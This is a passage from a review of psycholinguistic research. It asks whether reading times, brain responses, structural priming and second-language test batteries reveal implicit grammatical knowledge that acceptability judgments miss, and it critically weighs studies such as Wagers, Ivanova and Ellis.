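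Other researchers have found that learners do react to plural errors. Wen and colleagues (2010) tested Chinese and Japanese speakers of English, and the advanced learners slowed down when reading phrases like "these beautiful house". In *Plural marking in the second language*, Choi and Ionin (2021) tested Korean and Mandarin speakers with a judgment task and self-paced reading. On both tasks, the learners noticed the wrong plural in "sunlights" but not in "furnitures". Korean speakers were better than Mandarin speakers at detecting the missing *-s* in "these boat", which fits the fact that Korean requires a plural marker in such phrases and Mandarin does not. The first language seems to matter, but learners can acquire an ending that works differently in their own language.

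A larger study suggests that the gap between knowing a rule and using it is often a matter of degree. In *Does productive agreement morphology increase sensitivity to agreement in a second language?*, Lago, Oltrogge and Stone (2025) tested 124 native speakers of German and 125 intermediate to advanced learners (67 with English as their first language and 58 with Spanish). Participants read correct sentences and versions in which a singular subject, such as *der Diplomat* ("the diplomat"), had a plural verb, such as *unterzeichneten* ("signed"). The learners also took an untimed test in which they chose the right verb for ten simple sentences.

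| First language | Score on untimed agreement test | Slowdown on the word after an error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | not tested | 31 ms | 21 to 41 ms |
| English | 98% | 17 ms | 0 to 34 ms |
| Spanish | 96% | 19 ms | −3 to 42 ms |

The learners had almost perfect scores on the untimed test but slowed down less at the errors than native speakers did. A direct comparison of the groups strongly supported this difference. Lago and colleagues conclude that applying an agreement rule while reading takes effort for learners even when they know the rule well. Spanish has far richer verb endings than English, but Spanish speakers were not noticeably more sensitive to the errors.

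The study probably exaggerates the gap between learners' knowledge and their use of it. The untimed test used sentences like "Sometimes the kids play in the garden", while the sentences in the reading task had a relative clause in the middle. Learners might have scored well below 96% if they had judged the harder sentences. The native speakers also took part online, while the learners took part in a laboratory. Still, the learners were sensitive to the errors, and probably reacted as native speakers did, but more weakly.

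### Learners who reject what they read without trouble

Reading studies provide less evidence of the opposite pattern, in which learners slow down at an error and then accept the sentence. Choi and Ionin measured both reading times and judgments, but the two agreed for nouns like "sunlights" and "furnitures".

*Acceptance and Online Interpretation of “Gender-Neutral Pronouns”* reports a different kind of disagreement, in experiments on singular "they" with native English speakers and two groups of Chinese learners. English speakers often use "they" for one person, as in "Someone left their coat", but many learners know the word only as a plural. In an untimed judgment task, native speakers fully accepted singular "they", while both groups of learners gave it low ratings. In self-paced reading, both groups of learners processed it much as native speakers did, and the more advanced learners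 showed no disruption.

The learners may have acquired singular "they" from exposure to English and then rejected it because of a rule they had learned. If so, their reading would be a better guide to how English works than their judgments, which would mainly show what they had been taught.

Jiang's results suggest another explanation. If Chinese learners tend not to use number as they read, they would not notice a mismatch at singular "they" and would look like native speakers even if they had never learned that English allows it. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the same learners slow down at a pronoun whose number is wrong. More generally, a reader may fail to slow down either because she finds the sentence acceptable or because she has not noticed the feature that makes it unacceptable.

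### Agreement attraction

Native speakers also fail to react fully to some errors, even though nobody doubts that they know the rule. President Reagan reportedly said in 1982 that "the sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand". The verb should be "makes" to agree with "weight", but the plural "figures" comes just before it. Linguists call this agreement attraction and the misleading noun the attractor. When speakers in experiments repeat and finish a phrase like "The key to the cabinets", they use a plural verb about 13% of the time. The reverse error, a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet", occurs only about 3% of the time.

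Readers are also less disturbed by such errors. In one experiment by Wagers and colleagues, with 56 people in the main analysis, the attractor stood between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets were". In another, with 28 people, it came before the subject, as in "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning", where "wave" is wrong because its subject is the singular "runner". The table gives the average time people spent on the word after the verb.

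| Type of sentence | After correct verb | After wrong verb | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet was/were | 314 ms | 416 ms | 102 ms |
| The key to the cabinets was/were | 321 ms | 358 ms | 37 ms |
| The driver who the runner waves/wave to | 337 ms | 399 ms | 62 ms |
| The drivers who the runner waves/wave to | 331 ms | 341 ms | 10 ms |

A plural attractor removed nearly two thirds of the slowdown in the first experiment. In the second, the remaining slowdown of 10 milliseconds was not statistically reliable. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that native English speakers do not know that "runner" takes a singular verb.

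Checking only neighbouring words cannot explain how readers behaved in the second experiment, because the words next to the verb were the same whether the sentence began with "driver" or "drivers". That simple explanation would fit "cabinets were", which sounds normal.

Another theory is that the plural spreads through the reader's mental representation of the subject, so that the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets" sometimes counts as plural. If so, readers should sometimes mistake a correct verb for an error, and the plural attractor should slow them down in "The key to the cabinets was" about as much as it speeds them up in the incorrect sentence. Wagers and colleagues found little sign of this slowdown. In a separate experiment with only correct sentences of this kind, people spent 339 milliseconds on the verb after a plural attractor and 338 after a singular one.

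They argue instead that attraction comes from a search of memory. After "The key to the cabinets", the reader expects a singular verb. When "were" appears, she searches back for a noun that is both plural and the subject. "Key" is singular and "cabinets" is not the subject, but each meets one of the two requirements, so the search sometimes returns "cabinets" and the error then seems to be resolved. A correct verb agrees with "key", so the reader has no need to search and the attractor has little effect.

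Later work broadly supports the difference between correct and incorrect sentences. Lago and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jäger and colleagues in which plural attractors sped up the reading of incorrect verbs by 22 milliseconds on average, with a 95% interval of 9 to 36. For correct sentences, the estimated speed-up was 7 milliseconds, and the interval included zero. The two experiments in the table found effects of about 58 milliseconds, much larger than the 22-millisecond average, so they probably make attraction look stronger than it usually is.

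Attraction affects judgments too. In 1971, the linguists Kimball and Aissen reported that sentences like the one with "drivers" and "wave" seem better than they should, and Clifton, Frazier and Deevy confirmed this experimentally in 1999. Such errors also get past the editors of the *New York Times*. A reader who stops to find the subject will conclude that the key *was*, not *were*, on the table. Deliberate judgment is therefore closer to the grammar than a first impression or a reading time.

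Attractors also affect brain responses. In both native speakers and advanced Chinese learners of English, Bian and colleagues recorded a P600 when a wrong verb followed a singular attractor, but an N400 when it followed a plural one. The learners' P600 was smaller. Since the P600 usually accompanies noticing an error, its absence after plural attractors fits the idea that they hid the error. Some other ERP studies found a smaller P600 rather than none, and a Dutch study found the opposite pattern, with an N400 after singular attractors and a P600 after plural ones.

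Attraction can be a sign of progress in learners, because the plural "cabinets" can mislead only readers who register that it is plural. In a self-paced reading study of Spanish that Bian and colleagues describe, Jegerski found attraction in native speakers and near-native learners but not in less advanced learners. The less advanced group avoided the illusion, probably because they were making less use of number.

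### Missing verbs and impossible comparisons

Attraction makes an incorrect sentence easier to read than it would otherwise be, but another illusion can make an incorrect sentence easier to read than the correct version. An example is "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated." It has three subjects (the apartment, the maid and the service) but only two verb phrases. The maid needs one too, such as "was cleaning every week" after "sent over", but many English speakers do not notice that it is missing.

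In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas found that people rated sentences of this kind no worse when the middle verb phrase was missing. Gibson and Thomas suggested that a reader who has met three subjects in a row struggles to keep expecting three verbs and forgets one.

Vasishth and colleagues (2010) examined the illusion in seven experiments with self-paced reading and eye-tracking. English speakers read the sentences more easily and quickly when the middle verb was missing, even though this made them ungrammatical. Unlike attraction errors, which still cause a reduced slowdown, the missing verb caused none. German speakers reading German had more difficulty when the verb was missing, as expected from the grammar. Verbs come at the end of German subordinate clauses, so German readers have more practice in waiting for them.

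The comparison with German makes it unlikely that English speakers lack the rule that every clause needs a verb. They follow it all the time in simpler sentences. The difference is whether they can keep track of three unfinished clauses, which affects both their reading times and their ordinary ratings. A slow judgment is the best guide to whether they know the rule, but only if they use the extra time to match each subject with a verb rather than rely on a general impression of the sentence.

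The comparative illusion involves meaning more than memory for verbs. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many English speakers, but few can say what it means. "More people" requires comparing two numbers of people, but "than I have" does not supply a second number.

Wellwood and colleagues (2018) found that people rated such sentences higher when the event was repeatable, such as a trip, than when it was not, such as graduating from high school. They suggest that listeners compare numbers of events instead of numbers of people, and so understand something like "People have been to Russia more times than I have". This evidence comes from ratings, so it mainly shows a quick judgment going wrong. Asking people to paraphrase the sentence is a better test than asking whether it sounds right, because people usually notice the problem when they try to explain it.

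These illusions weaken the idea that online measures reveal a person's true grammar while judgments add errors. Reading and quick judgments both depend on memory and expectation as well as grammar. When both reflect the same misreading of a sentence, they can agree and still misrepresent the language.

### Children's looks

Young children cannot give useful acceptability judgments, so researchers sometimes measure where they look instead. In a typical experiment, a child sees a picture of one object beside a picture of several and hears a sentence about one of the pictures. *The iPad as a Research Tool for the Understanding of English Plurals* describes a study in which two- and three-year-olds looked more at the matching picture after hearing sentences like "Look, there are some blickets". Yet many preschool children fail the "wug" task, in which an adult shows them one imaginary creature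 called a wug and asks for the plural.

The children's looks seem to show a knowledge of plurals that their answers do not, but the comparison is weak evidence for a separate, hidden knowledge of grammar. The words "are" and "some" also indicate more than one blicket, so the children could have found the right picture without understanding the *-s*. The wug task is also harder, because the child has to produce a new form aloud. *The iPad as a Research Tool for the Understanding of English Plurals* notes that two-year-olds already use plural endings in their own speech, so their failure with "wug" may come from the demands of the task.

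### Other causes of a slowdown

Slower reading does not always mean that a rule has been broken, because a plural noun alone can slow readers more than some errors do. In the experiment with simple agreement errors, people spent 480 milliseconds on the word after a plural subject and 417 on the word after a singular one. This 63-millisecond difference appeared before the verb, when every sentence was still correct, and it was larger than the 45 milliseconds that an incorrect verb added on the verb itself.

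Wagers and colleagues put an adverb between the subject and the verb, which let them recognise that the plural noun was slowing readers. Without the adverb, this delay could have looked like a reaction to the verb. They think this confusion is why some earlier studies seemed to find attraction in correct sentences.

Researchers can also correct for spillover statistically, by accounting for how long each person spent on the two preceding words. When Wagers and colleagues did this for sentences like "The key to the cabinets were", the speed-up due to a plural attractor fell from 58 to 33 milliseconds but was still reliable.

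Chance can produce differences of a similar size. In the same experiment, the correct and incorrect sentences were identical up to the verb, so a plural attractor should have had the same effect in both when people first read it. But people took 32 milliseconds longer to read the plural noun than the singular in the correct sentences, and only 3 milliseconds longer in the incorrect ones. This gap was statistically significant, but it must have been an accident, since no reader could know which verb was coming. The slowdowns of 17 and 19 milliseconds in the learners of German are smaller than this accidental gap, so each needs support from other studies.

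Surprise is harder to rule out, because readers also slow down at rare or unexpected words in correct sentences, and most errors are unusual combinations of words. A learner who hesitates after "several of the board member" may know the plural rule, or may only have seen "members" often in such phrases and "member" rarely. The N400 that *tu adorez* produced in beginners may also have been a response to an unfamiliar combination. Invented nouns would help separate these possibilities, because nobody has seen "several of the blicket" or "several of the blickets" before.

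Like a brain response, a pause also leaves open whether the reader was aware of the error.

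## Structural priming and what speakers produce

Brain responses and reading times measure how people understand sentences. Speakers also reveal something about their grammar when they choose one structure over another, which they do without much thought. Researchers can influence these choices through structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered or to process it more easily.

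In psychologist Kathryn Bock's classic 1986 experiment, people repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture. The sentence was either active ("One of the fans punched the referee") or passive ("The referee was punched by one of the fans"). After repeating a passive, people were more likely to use another passive for the picture, such as "The church is being struck by lightning". Psychologists call the first sentence the prime and the second the target.

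The two passives have different content words, but both contain "by" and a form of "be", so people might have just repeated the small words. Bock tested this in 1989 with sentences about giving. English speakers can say "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man" or use the double-object form, "The girl is handing the man a paintbrush". People used the version with "to" more often after "The secretary baked the cake for her boss", which has a similar structure but no "to". Rhythm does not explain the effect either. "Susan brought a book to Stella" made the version with "to" more likely, but "Susan brought a book to study", which has the same rhythm, did not.

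Hearing or reading a structure is enough to make people more likely to use it, and they mostly do so without noticing. Branigan and Pickering add that priming occurs in children, people with amnesia and people with aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. The amnesia result suggests that speakers need not consciously remember the prime.

### The case against relying on judgments

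Branigan and Pickering argue that priming should end linguists' reliance on acceptability judgments. One reason is that it is hard to tell what caused a judgment, a problem they call source ambiguity. For example, linguists disagree about whether "What did who visit?" sounds bad because it breaks a rule or because it is hard to process. Researchers can also use priming with small children and some patients who cannot judge sentences, since many of them can still hear one sentence and then produce another.

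Their most ambitious reason is that linguists can learn from judgments, at best, which strings of words belong to the language, but not how speakers group those words. Linguists have other tests for finding the groups, but these conflict. In "The woman gave the child a cake and the dog a bone", "and" seems to join two units, "the child a cake" and "the dog a bone". But nobody says "It was the child a cake that the woman gave", which suggests that "the child a cake" is not a unit.

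Researchers can use priming to compare structures directly. If people use a structure more often after sentence A than after sentence B, A probably has more in common with that structure than B does. Passives are one of Branigan and Pickering's main examples. In many theories, the subject of a passive starts out as the object of the verb and moves to the front, leaving a silent trace. A sentence like "The plane was landing by the tower" involves no such movement, yet sentences of this kind prime passives. Branigan and Pickering conclude that speakers represent only the surface arrangement the two share, without any movement.

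When priming and judgments conflict, they recommend trusting the priming. When some critics took this as a call to abandon judgments altogether, they replied that linguists should keep using judgments but not treat them as decisive.

### What the critics replied

The journal published 30 commentaries on the article. Most commentators welcomed priming as a method but doubted that it deserves special status.

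Several researchers argued that priming depends partly on general memory. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland wrote that it depends on implicit memory, which serves many purposes besides language, and that nobody knows how these memories relate to the representations people build while understanding a sentence. Hartsuiker and Bernolet suspected that conscious memory contributes too. Priming is stronger when the prime and the target have the same verb, and this extra effect fades much sooner than the rest of the priming effect. Speakers may be using the repeated verb as a cue to recall the earlier sentence, in which case priming is not a purely implicit measure.

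MacDonald and Weiss suggested that structural priming may be one case of a general habit of repeating recent actions. When a target gradually moves from one side to the other, children and tamarin monkeys tend to keep reaching with the hand they have been using. Stacking blocks in a certain way also seems to affect which sentence structures people choose.

General memory could explain why people repeat a sentence structure, but they can only repeat patterns they have registered. If they repeat the double-object form with new nouns and a new verb, they must still have registered something more abstract than the words.

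Source ambiguity is a more serious problem, because priming has a version of it too. Two sentences that prime each other may share the same word grouping, word order or order of roles, such as giver, gift and recipient. Kwon and Lee pointed out that in most of the well-known experiments, the prime and target match in both word order and grouping. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell, but it's far from simple*, make a similar point about roles and cite studies in which the order of roles had an effect of its own. Priming therefore shows that two sentences share something, but identifying what they share often takes many experiments.

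Branigan and Pickering replied that a large set of experiments can rule out the alternatives one by one. They also argued that priming from hearing to speaking must reflect stored structure, because understanding and producing a sentence are different processes. Antje Meyer, another commentator, was not convinced that the two share no processes.

Many priming effects are also too weak to answer detailed questions about grammar. Mahowald and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies and confirmed that the basic effect is robust. But studies comparing the sizes of priming effects had an average statistical power of 53%, so they would miss a real difference almost half the time. Mahowald and colleagues recommend several hundred participants for such comparisons, which almost no study has had. They add that Branigan and Pickering often base a claim on a single paper.

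Priming in speech also requires a choice between two acceptable structures. Speakers of English have no such choice in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so the method is hard to apply to subject-verb agreement, which most of the reading studies tested. Branigan and Pickering answer that researchers can also look for priming in reading times and brain responses. But researchers then need to interpret those measures as well.

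### Judgments that pick up more than priming

Judgments sometimes show a difference that priming does not. Messenger and colleagues found that passives with "licked", "scared" and "ignored" primed other passives equally well. They took this as evidence that speakers represent the passive the same way regardless of the kind of verb in it. Ben Ambridge and colleagues then asked adults to rate similar sentences on a five-point scale. The adults rated passives with verbs like "ignore" lower than the others, but showed no such preference in active sentences.

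Ambridge thinks the rating scale was more sensitive than the priming task. On each priming trial, the speaker either produces the structure or does not, while a rating can register a small difference. Researchers make the same argument for using brain responses instead of yes-or-no judgments, but here the judgment is the finer measure. The lower ratings could also come from how rarely people use "ignore" in the passive, so they do not prove that the grammar treats the verb differently.

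A study of American Sign Language does not show a similar gap, because its priming results and earlier judgment results did not disagree about the same structure. Hall, Mayberry and Ferreira tested deaf adults who had met no accessible language until after early childhood. These adults showed the same priming effects as native signers, although such adults had done poorly in earlier research when judging complex sentences. But the priming study tested only whether an adjective came before or after its noun, and earlier research had found no difference between early and late learners on that. Hall and colleagues could not use priming to test the more complex structures that cause late learners trouble, because the sign language has no alternatives to them.

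### Priming by ungrammatical sentences

If people call a sentence ungrammatical but it still primes them, they may know implicitly that it is grammatical, or they may have mentally corrected it. Several experiments by Iva Ivanova and her colleagues help distinguish these explanations.

Ivanova, Pickering and colleagues (2012), in *The comprehension of anomalous sentences*, used primes with anomalous verbs. One experiment used invented verbs, and another used real verbs that fitted neither the meaning nor the structure of the sentence. Both kinds of prime had the same effect on people's choices as well-formed sentences did. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that listeners build a normal sentence structure even without help from the verb.

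In *Do you what I say?*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues (2017) used sentences with no verb, such as "The waitress the book to the monk". These sentences influenced people's descriptions of pictures as strongly as complete sentences did. Comparing the size of two priming effects takes many participants, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but it clearly showed that a sentence without a verb can prime.

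No English speaker considers "The waitress the book to the monk" a complete and grammatical sentence, even implicitly. Priming by a rejected sentence is therefore not enough to show that the listener's grammar allows it. Ivanova and colleagues think people reconstruct the missing part. The order of the nouns and the word "to" leave little doubt about the structure, and a verb like "gives" fits the gap.

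*The relationship between priming and linguistic representations is mediated by processing constraints* (Slevc and Ivanova, 2017) describes an experiment that provides further evidence for repair. "The waitress gave the book the monk" is a grammatical double-object sentence, but it means that the book received the monk. After hearing sentences like this, people tended to use the version with "to" rather than the double-object form they had just heard. Apparently, they had understood "gave the book to the monk" and were primed by that corrected sentence.

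Repair does not explain all structural priming. A speaker might begin "The mechanic is giving the new part", hesitate, and change it to "is recognizing the new part". Slevc and Ivanova report that the abandoned beginning still affects the structure listeners use next. Listeners may therefore reuse a structure they briefly built and then discarded.

Listeners also remember some of what was odd about a sentence after they have made sense of it. *The effect of anomalous utterances on language production* reports two experiments with primes such as "The doctor existed the pirate the balloon". When people then described a picture, they tended to reuse the prime's structure with any verb, but more so when they had to use the same odd verb. They must have linked "exist" with the double-object form while listening. Someone who had replaced "existed" with "gave" and kept only the repaired version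 would have no reason to make that link.

Most likely, listeners find a familiar structure in the words, fill in what is missing and remember the unusual combination. The double-object form is ordinary English, and people can recognise it even with a verb that does not allow it. They judge the whole sentence, including the verb, so they can reject the sentence and still reuse its structure without any conflict between two kinds of knowledge.

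### Getting people to say "donates the soldier the apple"

A stricter test is whether people will produce an ungrammatical sentence themselves. Ivanova, Pickering and colleagues (2012) tested this in *How do people produce ungrammatical utterances?* with sentences like "The dancer donates the soldier the apple". Most English speakers reject this because "donate" requires "to", although "give" works with or without it.

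The researchers compared two explanations of why people might produce such a sentence. Hearing the double-object form might make it more active in general, so that it spreads to verbs that do not normally allow it, or people might have to hear the form with that particular verb. In four experiments, people produced the ungrammatical combination only after hearing an ungrammatical sentence with the same verb. Grammatical double-object sentences did not lead to it, and neither did ungrammatical ones with a different verb.

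The result is evidence against the idea that speakers implicitly know the sentence is grammatical. If their implicit grammar already allowed the double-object form with "donate", hearing that form with another verb should sometimes have led them to produce it with "donate". Instead, they had to hear "donate" itself in that form first. They seem to have picked up the combination from the prime and occasionally copied it. Branigan and Pickering accept something like this, and say that priming can change a speaker's representation, at least temporarily.

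Second-language learners may be different. *The role of cross-linguistic structural priming in contact-induced language change* (Jacob, Ilen and Engemann, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Vega Mendoza and colleagues in which grammatical primes were enough to prime ungrammatical sentences in learners of English. The learners may have been less sure which verbs allow the double-object form. If so, their speech would reflect a gap in their knowledge, regardless of how they judged the sentences.

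Priming can also teach people a structure they did not know. Meyer's commentary describes an experiment with readers unfamiliar with "The car needs cleaned", which is normal in some English dialects. After reading several such sentences, they found new ones easier to read, and even sentences like "The copier will recycled", which have a similar structure. Branigan and Pickering compare priming to a snapshot of a person's language at one moment, and add that repeated judging also changes people's judgments. Both points are fair, but a researcher looking for hidden knowledge needs to know that it was there before the experiment, and the prime may have just supplied it.

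### Turkish primes and ungrammatical German

Jacob and colleagues looked for priming between Turkish and German in people who had grown up in Germany with Turkish at home. German makes a comparison by adding an ending to the adjective, so *interessant* ("interesting") becomes *interessanter*. Turkish puts a separate word, *daha* ("more"), before the adjective. A German sentence with *mehr interessant*, literally "more interesting", follows the Turkish pattern and is ungrammatical.

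The 36 participants, who rated their German as better than their Turkish, read pairs of sentences a word or two at a time. The prime was always a correct Turkish sentence, either a comparison such as "Jülide finds it more comfortable to live in a large house" or the same sentence without *daha*. The target that followed was a German sentence containing an error like *mehr interessant*. Participants read the error faster after a Turkish comparison (p = 0.014), but only by about 5%, or roughly 25 milliseconds. Reading times did not differ for any other part of the German sentences.

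Jacob and colleagues then asked another 35 Turkish–German bilinguals, and 30 Germans who had grown up speaking only German, to rate the German sentences from 1 to 7. Both groups rated most of them near the bottom of the scale. The bilinguals' ratings were slightly higher, but only for the incorrect comparisons.

The study seems to show that a prime makes a structure easier to process even for people who know the structure is wrong. But the readers and the raters were different people, so nobody can check whether those who rejected the sentences most firmly also showed priming. The bilinguals were also a little more tolerant of the errors than the other Germans were, so their judgments partly reflected the effect seen in the reading times.

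The prime may also have helped for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Daha* and *mehr* both mean "more", so reading one could make it easier to recognise the other. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract idea of comparison could also be responsible, which would help with *interessanter* as well. Repeating the experiment with correct German comparisons would help to decide whether the effect is structural, because a purely structural effect should be much weaker there.

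Even if the structure did carry over, the bilinguals need not have implicitly believed that German allows it. They knew the pattern from Turkish, where it is correct, and may just have had it in mind while reading German.

In speech, priming across languages has been harder to find for ungrammatical structures. Hopp and Jackson tested German learners of English in 2023 and found priming only for well-formed English sentences. Speakers were sometimes less likely to produce an ungrammatical structure after a German prime. Jacob and colleagues suggest that speakers consider the ungrammatical form but stop themselves before saying it. Younger speakers may stop themselves less often. Bilingual children aged four to eight put Dutch adjectives in the wrong place more often after hearing French or Spanish phrases with the same order, although the children may not have considered that order wrong.

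### Forms that people use but say they don't

In a priming experiment, the researcher provides the structure, but recordings of ordinary speech can show what people say unprompted. The sociolinguist William Labov studied speakers in Philadelphia, where some people use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Houses are expensive anymore". Some speakers denied that they would ever say this and then used it in conversation.

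These speakers' use of "anymore" is better evidence of implicit knowledge than the priming experiments offer. They used the word with its local dialect meaning, though nobody had just given them a sentence to copy or repair. They must have learned that meaning, even if they could not report learning it.

Speakers' denials that they use a form are harder to interpret. Someone who says "I never say that" is describing a personal habit, and the answer depends on memory and on how the speaker wants to appear. The form may sound natural to them in conversation but wrong when a researcher asks about it. To show that the judgment itself was mistaken, a researcher would have to record the speaker using the form repeatedly and check that the same speaker finds it unacceptable, rather than unfashionable or uneducated.

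Repeated use is still not conclusive, because some errors are common. *'Bad' Grammar and the Language Faculty* gives the examples "There's twelve months in a year" and "between John and I", which speakers of standard English often produce even though people regard them as mistakes. According to this account, the prescribed forms are too demanding to produce reliably in some sentences. To say "There are twelve months", for instance, a speaker has to know that a plural noun is coming before choosing the verb.

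These sentences could therefore be slips by people who know the rule, or they could follow the speakers' own grammar, and their stated objection could come from school. Frequency cannot show which explanation is right, since people who know the agreement rule also make attraction errors fairly often. A more informative test is whether speakers still use a form when they have plenty of time and no reason to follow a textbook. If they do, the form is probably part of their grammar.

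### Patients with Wernicke's aphasia

Priming also occurs between single words. In semantic priming, people recognise "nurse" as a word faster after "doctor" than after an unrelated word such as "table". This involves word meanings rather than sentence structure, but it led to an early example of a gap between priming and judgment.

People with Wernicke's aphasia usually speak fluently but have trouble understanding language. In 1981 William Milberg and Sheila Blumstein asked such patients to decide whether strings of letters were real words and, in a separate task, whether pairs of words were related in meaning. The patients did poorly at judging meanings, yet they still recognised words faster after related ones. The results suggested that the patients had kept much of their knowledge of word meanings but could not use it deliberately.

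Repair cannot explain this result, because the words contained no errors. But the two tasks make different demands. To judge whether "doctor" and "nurse" are related, a patient has to understand the question, keep both words in mind and decide what counts as related. Someone with difficulty understanding language could fail at any of these steps. The other task doesn't require the patient to compare the words.

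The priming may also need less knowledge than the judgment does. "Doctor" and "nurse" often occur together, so a patient could keep an association between them that speeds up recognition, even after losing some of the knowledge needed to explain what a nurse does.

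## Tests that try to separate hidden knowledge from biased or noisy answers

Random error, response bias or an extra skill that only one test requires can all produce a dissociation between tests even when there is no hidden knowledge. Researchers who study second-language learners usually check for this by giving the same people many tests and seeing which scores correlate.

### Five tests and two factors

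If learners have separate implicit and explicit knowledge, someone who does well on one test of implicit knowledge should tend to do well on the others, even if she does badly on tests of explicit knowledge. Ellis designed his tests around this idea and gave them to 20 native speakers of English and 91 learners, most of whom spoke Chinese as their first language. On average, the learners had studied English for ten years but had lived in an English-speaking country for less than two.

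Three of the tests put people under time pressure. In the imitation test, they heard a statement, said whether they agreed with it, and then repeated it in correct English. Half the statements contained an error, which people had to correct while thinking mainly about the meaning. In the narrative test, they had three minutes to retell a story. In the timed judgment test, they had between 1.8 and 6.24 seconds to decide whether each of 68 written sentences was grammatical. The untimed judgment test used the same sentences with no time limit. In the metalinguistic test, also untimed, people chose the rule that explained an error and found examples of terms such as "preposition" and "finite verb".

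Ellis analysed the learners' scores with a form of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The table also gives each test's reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when scores contain more random error.

| Test | Reliability | Native speakers' average | Learners' average | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
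|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.88 | 94% | 51% | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Narrative | 0.85 | 99% | 72% | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Timed judgment | 0.81 | 80% | 54% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Untimed judgment | 0.83 | 96% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Metalinguistic | 0.90 | 57% | 53% | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Ellis interpreted factor 1 as implicit knowledge and factor 2 as explicit knowledge. The untimed judgment test loaded on both, apparently because learners handled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. Their scores on the grammatical sentences correlated more strongly with imitation (0.58) than with the metalinguistic test (0.27). For the ungrammatical sentences, the pattern was reversed (0.38 and 0.63). Learners may accept a grammatical sentence by feel but look for a rule when something seems wrong.

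The evidence for a second factor is weaker than it looks in the table. Factor 2 explained only 16% of the variation in scores, less than the 20% that each of the five tests contributes. Researchers often discard such factors, but Ellis kept this one partly because he had designed the tests to measure two things.

Random error does not explain why the imitation and metalinguistic tests had so little in common, however. Error weakens a correlation, and there is a standard formula for estimating what the correlation would be without it:

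corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The two tests had a correlation of 0.28. Correcting for noise, using the tests' reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.90, raises it only slightly, to 0.28 / √(0.88 × 0.90), or about 0.31, so the tests did measure different things.

It is less clear that these factors were implicit and explicit knowledge. Native speakers did far better than learners at imitation but barely better on the metalinguistic test, which seems to depend heavily on grammatical terms that people learn at school. On the timed judgment test, a slow reader with perfect grammar would get a poor score, because Ellis set each time limit at the native speakers' average response time plus 20% and counted unanswered sentences as wrong. Even the native speakers' average fell from 96% without a limit to 80% with one. Factor 1 may therefore partly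 reflect how quickly people can read and speak English. Ellis acknowledges that his design could not separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of concentrating on meaning.

### One factor or two

In 2007 Ellis and Shawn Loewen reanalysed the same scores with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well factors specified in advance reproduce the observed correlations. The two-factor model fitted well, and the factors correlated at 0.51. But Ellis and Loewen did not test whether a single factor would fit just as well. In 2019 Vafaee and Kachinske, in *The Inadequate Use of Confirmatory Factor Analysis in Second Language Acquisition*, ran that comparison on their data and on data from two similar studies.

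For Ellis's learners, a one-factor model fitted much worse than a two-factor model, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 32.5 compared with 1.5. Vafaee and Kachinske then allowed the untimed judgment and metalinguistic tests to share something besides the single factor, and the one-factor model's chi-square fell to exactly the same value as the two-factor model's.

The two models would fit any data equally well, because a factor that includes only two tests just explains why those two correlate so strongly with each other, and a direct link between the tests does the same. Vafaee and Kachinske attribute the link to similar methods, because both tests give people unlimited time to look for errors. But learners can also best use explicit knowledge under those conditions, so the statistics cannot show whether the link reflects similar methods or explicit knowledge.

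The two other studies provide better evidence against separate factors. Melissa Bowles tested 30 people in Spanish, and Runhan Zhang used English tests modelled on Ellis's. In both studies the two factors correlated at nearly 0.9, and a single factor fitted about as well as two. Bowles could hardly have distinguished such similar factors with only 30 people, but the correlation she found gives little reason to think her tests measured different things.

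A high correlation does not prove that learners have only one kind of knowledge. Children who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at spelling too, though these are different skills. Similarly, learners who have spent more time on a language usually know more rules and have a better feel for what sounds right. Vafaee and Kachinske accept that implicit and explicit knowledge are distinct, and dispute only that these tests measure them separately.

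### What a timed judgment measures

The timed judgment test has caused the most disagreement. Ellis reasoned that learners have no time to consult rules, so they must rely on implicit knowledge. But Robert DeKeyser, a researcher on second-language learning, has argued that people can practise an explicit rule until they apply it quickly and with little effort. Researchers call this automatized explicit knowledge. It would help on a timed test, and to an observer it may look just like implicit knowledge.

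Eye movements show that time pressure changes how learners judge sentences. Godfroid, Loewen and colleagues (2015), in *Timed and Untimed Grammaticality Judgments Measure Distinct Types of Knowledge*, recorded the eye movements of 20 native and 40 non-native speakers of English as they judged whether sentences were grammatical, with and without a time limit. Under time pressure, the non-native speakers looked back at earlier words less often, but the native speakers did not change. Looking back probably indicates deliberate checking. If so, the learners checked sentences when they had time, and the native speakers didn't depend on checking.

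This supports Ellis's view that the two tests measure different things, but not his view of what the timed test measures, because a learner who applies a well-practised rule on first reading has no need to look back either. Both groups also looked back more at correct sentences in the untimed test, perhaps because it takes longer to be sure that a sentence contains no error than to find one. That habit comes from the task rather than from knowledge of English. A follow-up, *Controlled and Automatic Processing in the Acceptability Judgment Task* (2022), added measures of the earliest eye movements to test whether time pressure affects automatic reading as well as deliberate checking.

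Suzuki (2015), in *Using New Measures of Implicit L2 Knowledge*, compared timed tests with measures that never ask about grammar. He tested 100 advanced learners of Japanese whose first language was Chinese. The latter measures included self-paced reading, eye-tracking and a word-monitoring task, in which people listen to a sentence and press a button when they hear a particular word. In an English version, the word might be "reading" in "The old woman enjoys reading many different famous novels". If people respond more slowly when the speaker says "enjoy" instead of "enjoys", they have registered the error without being asked to look for it.

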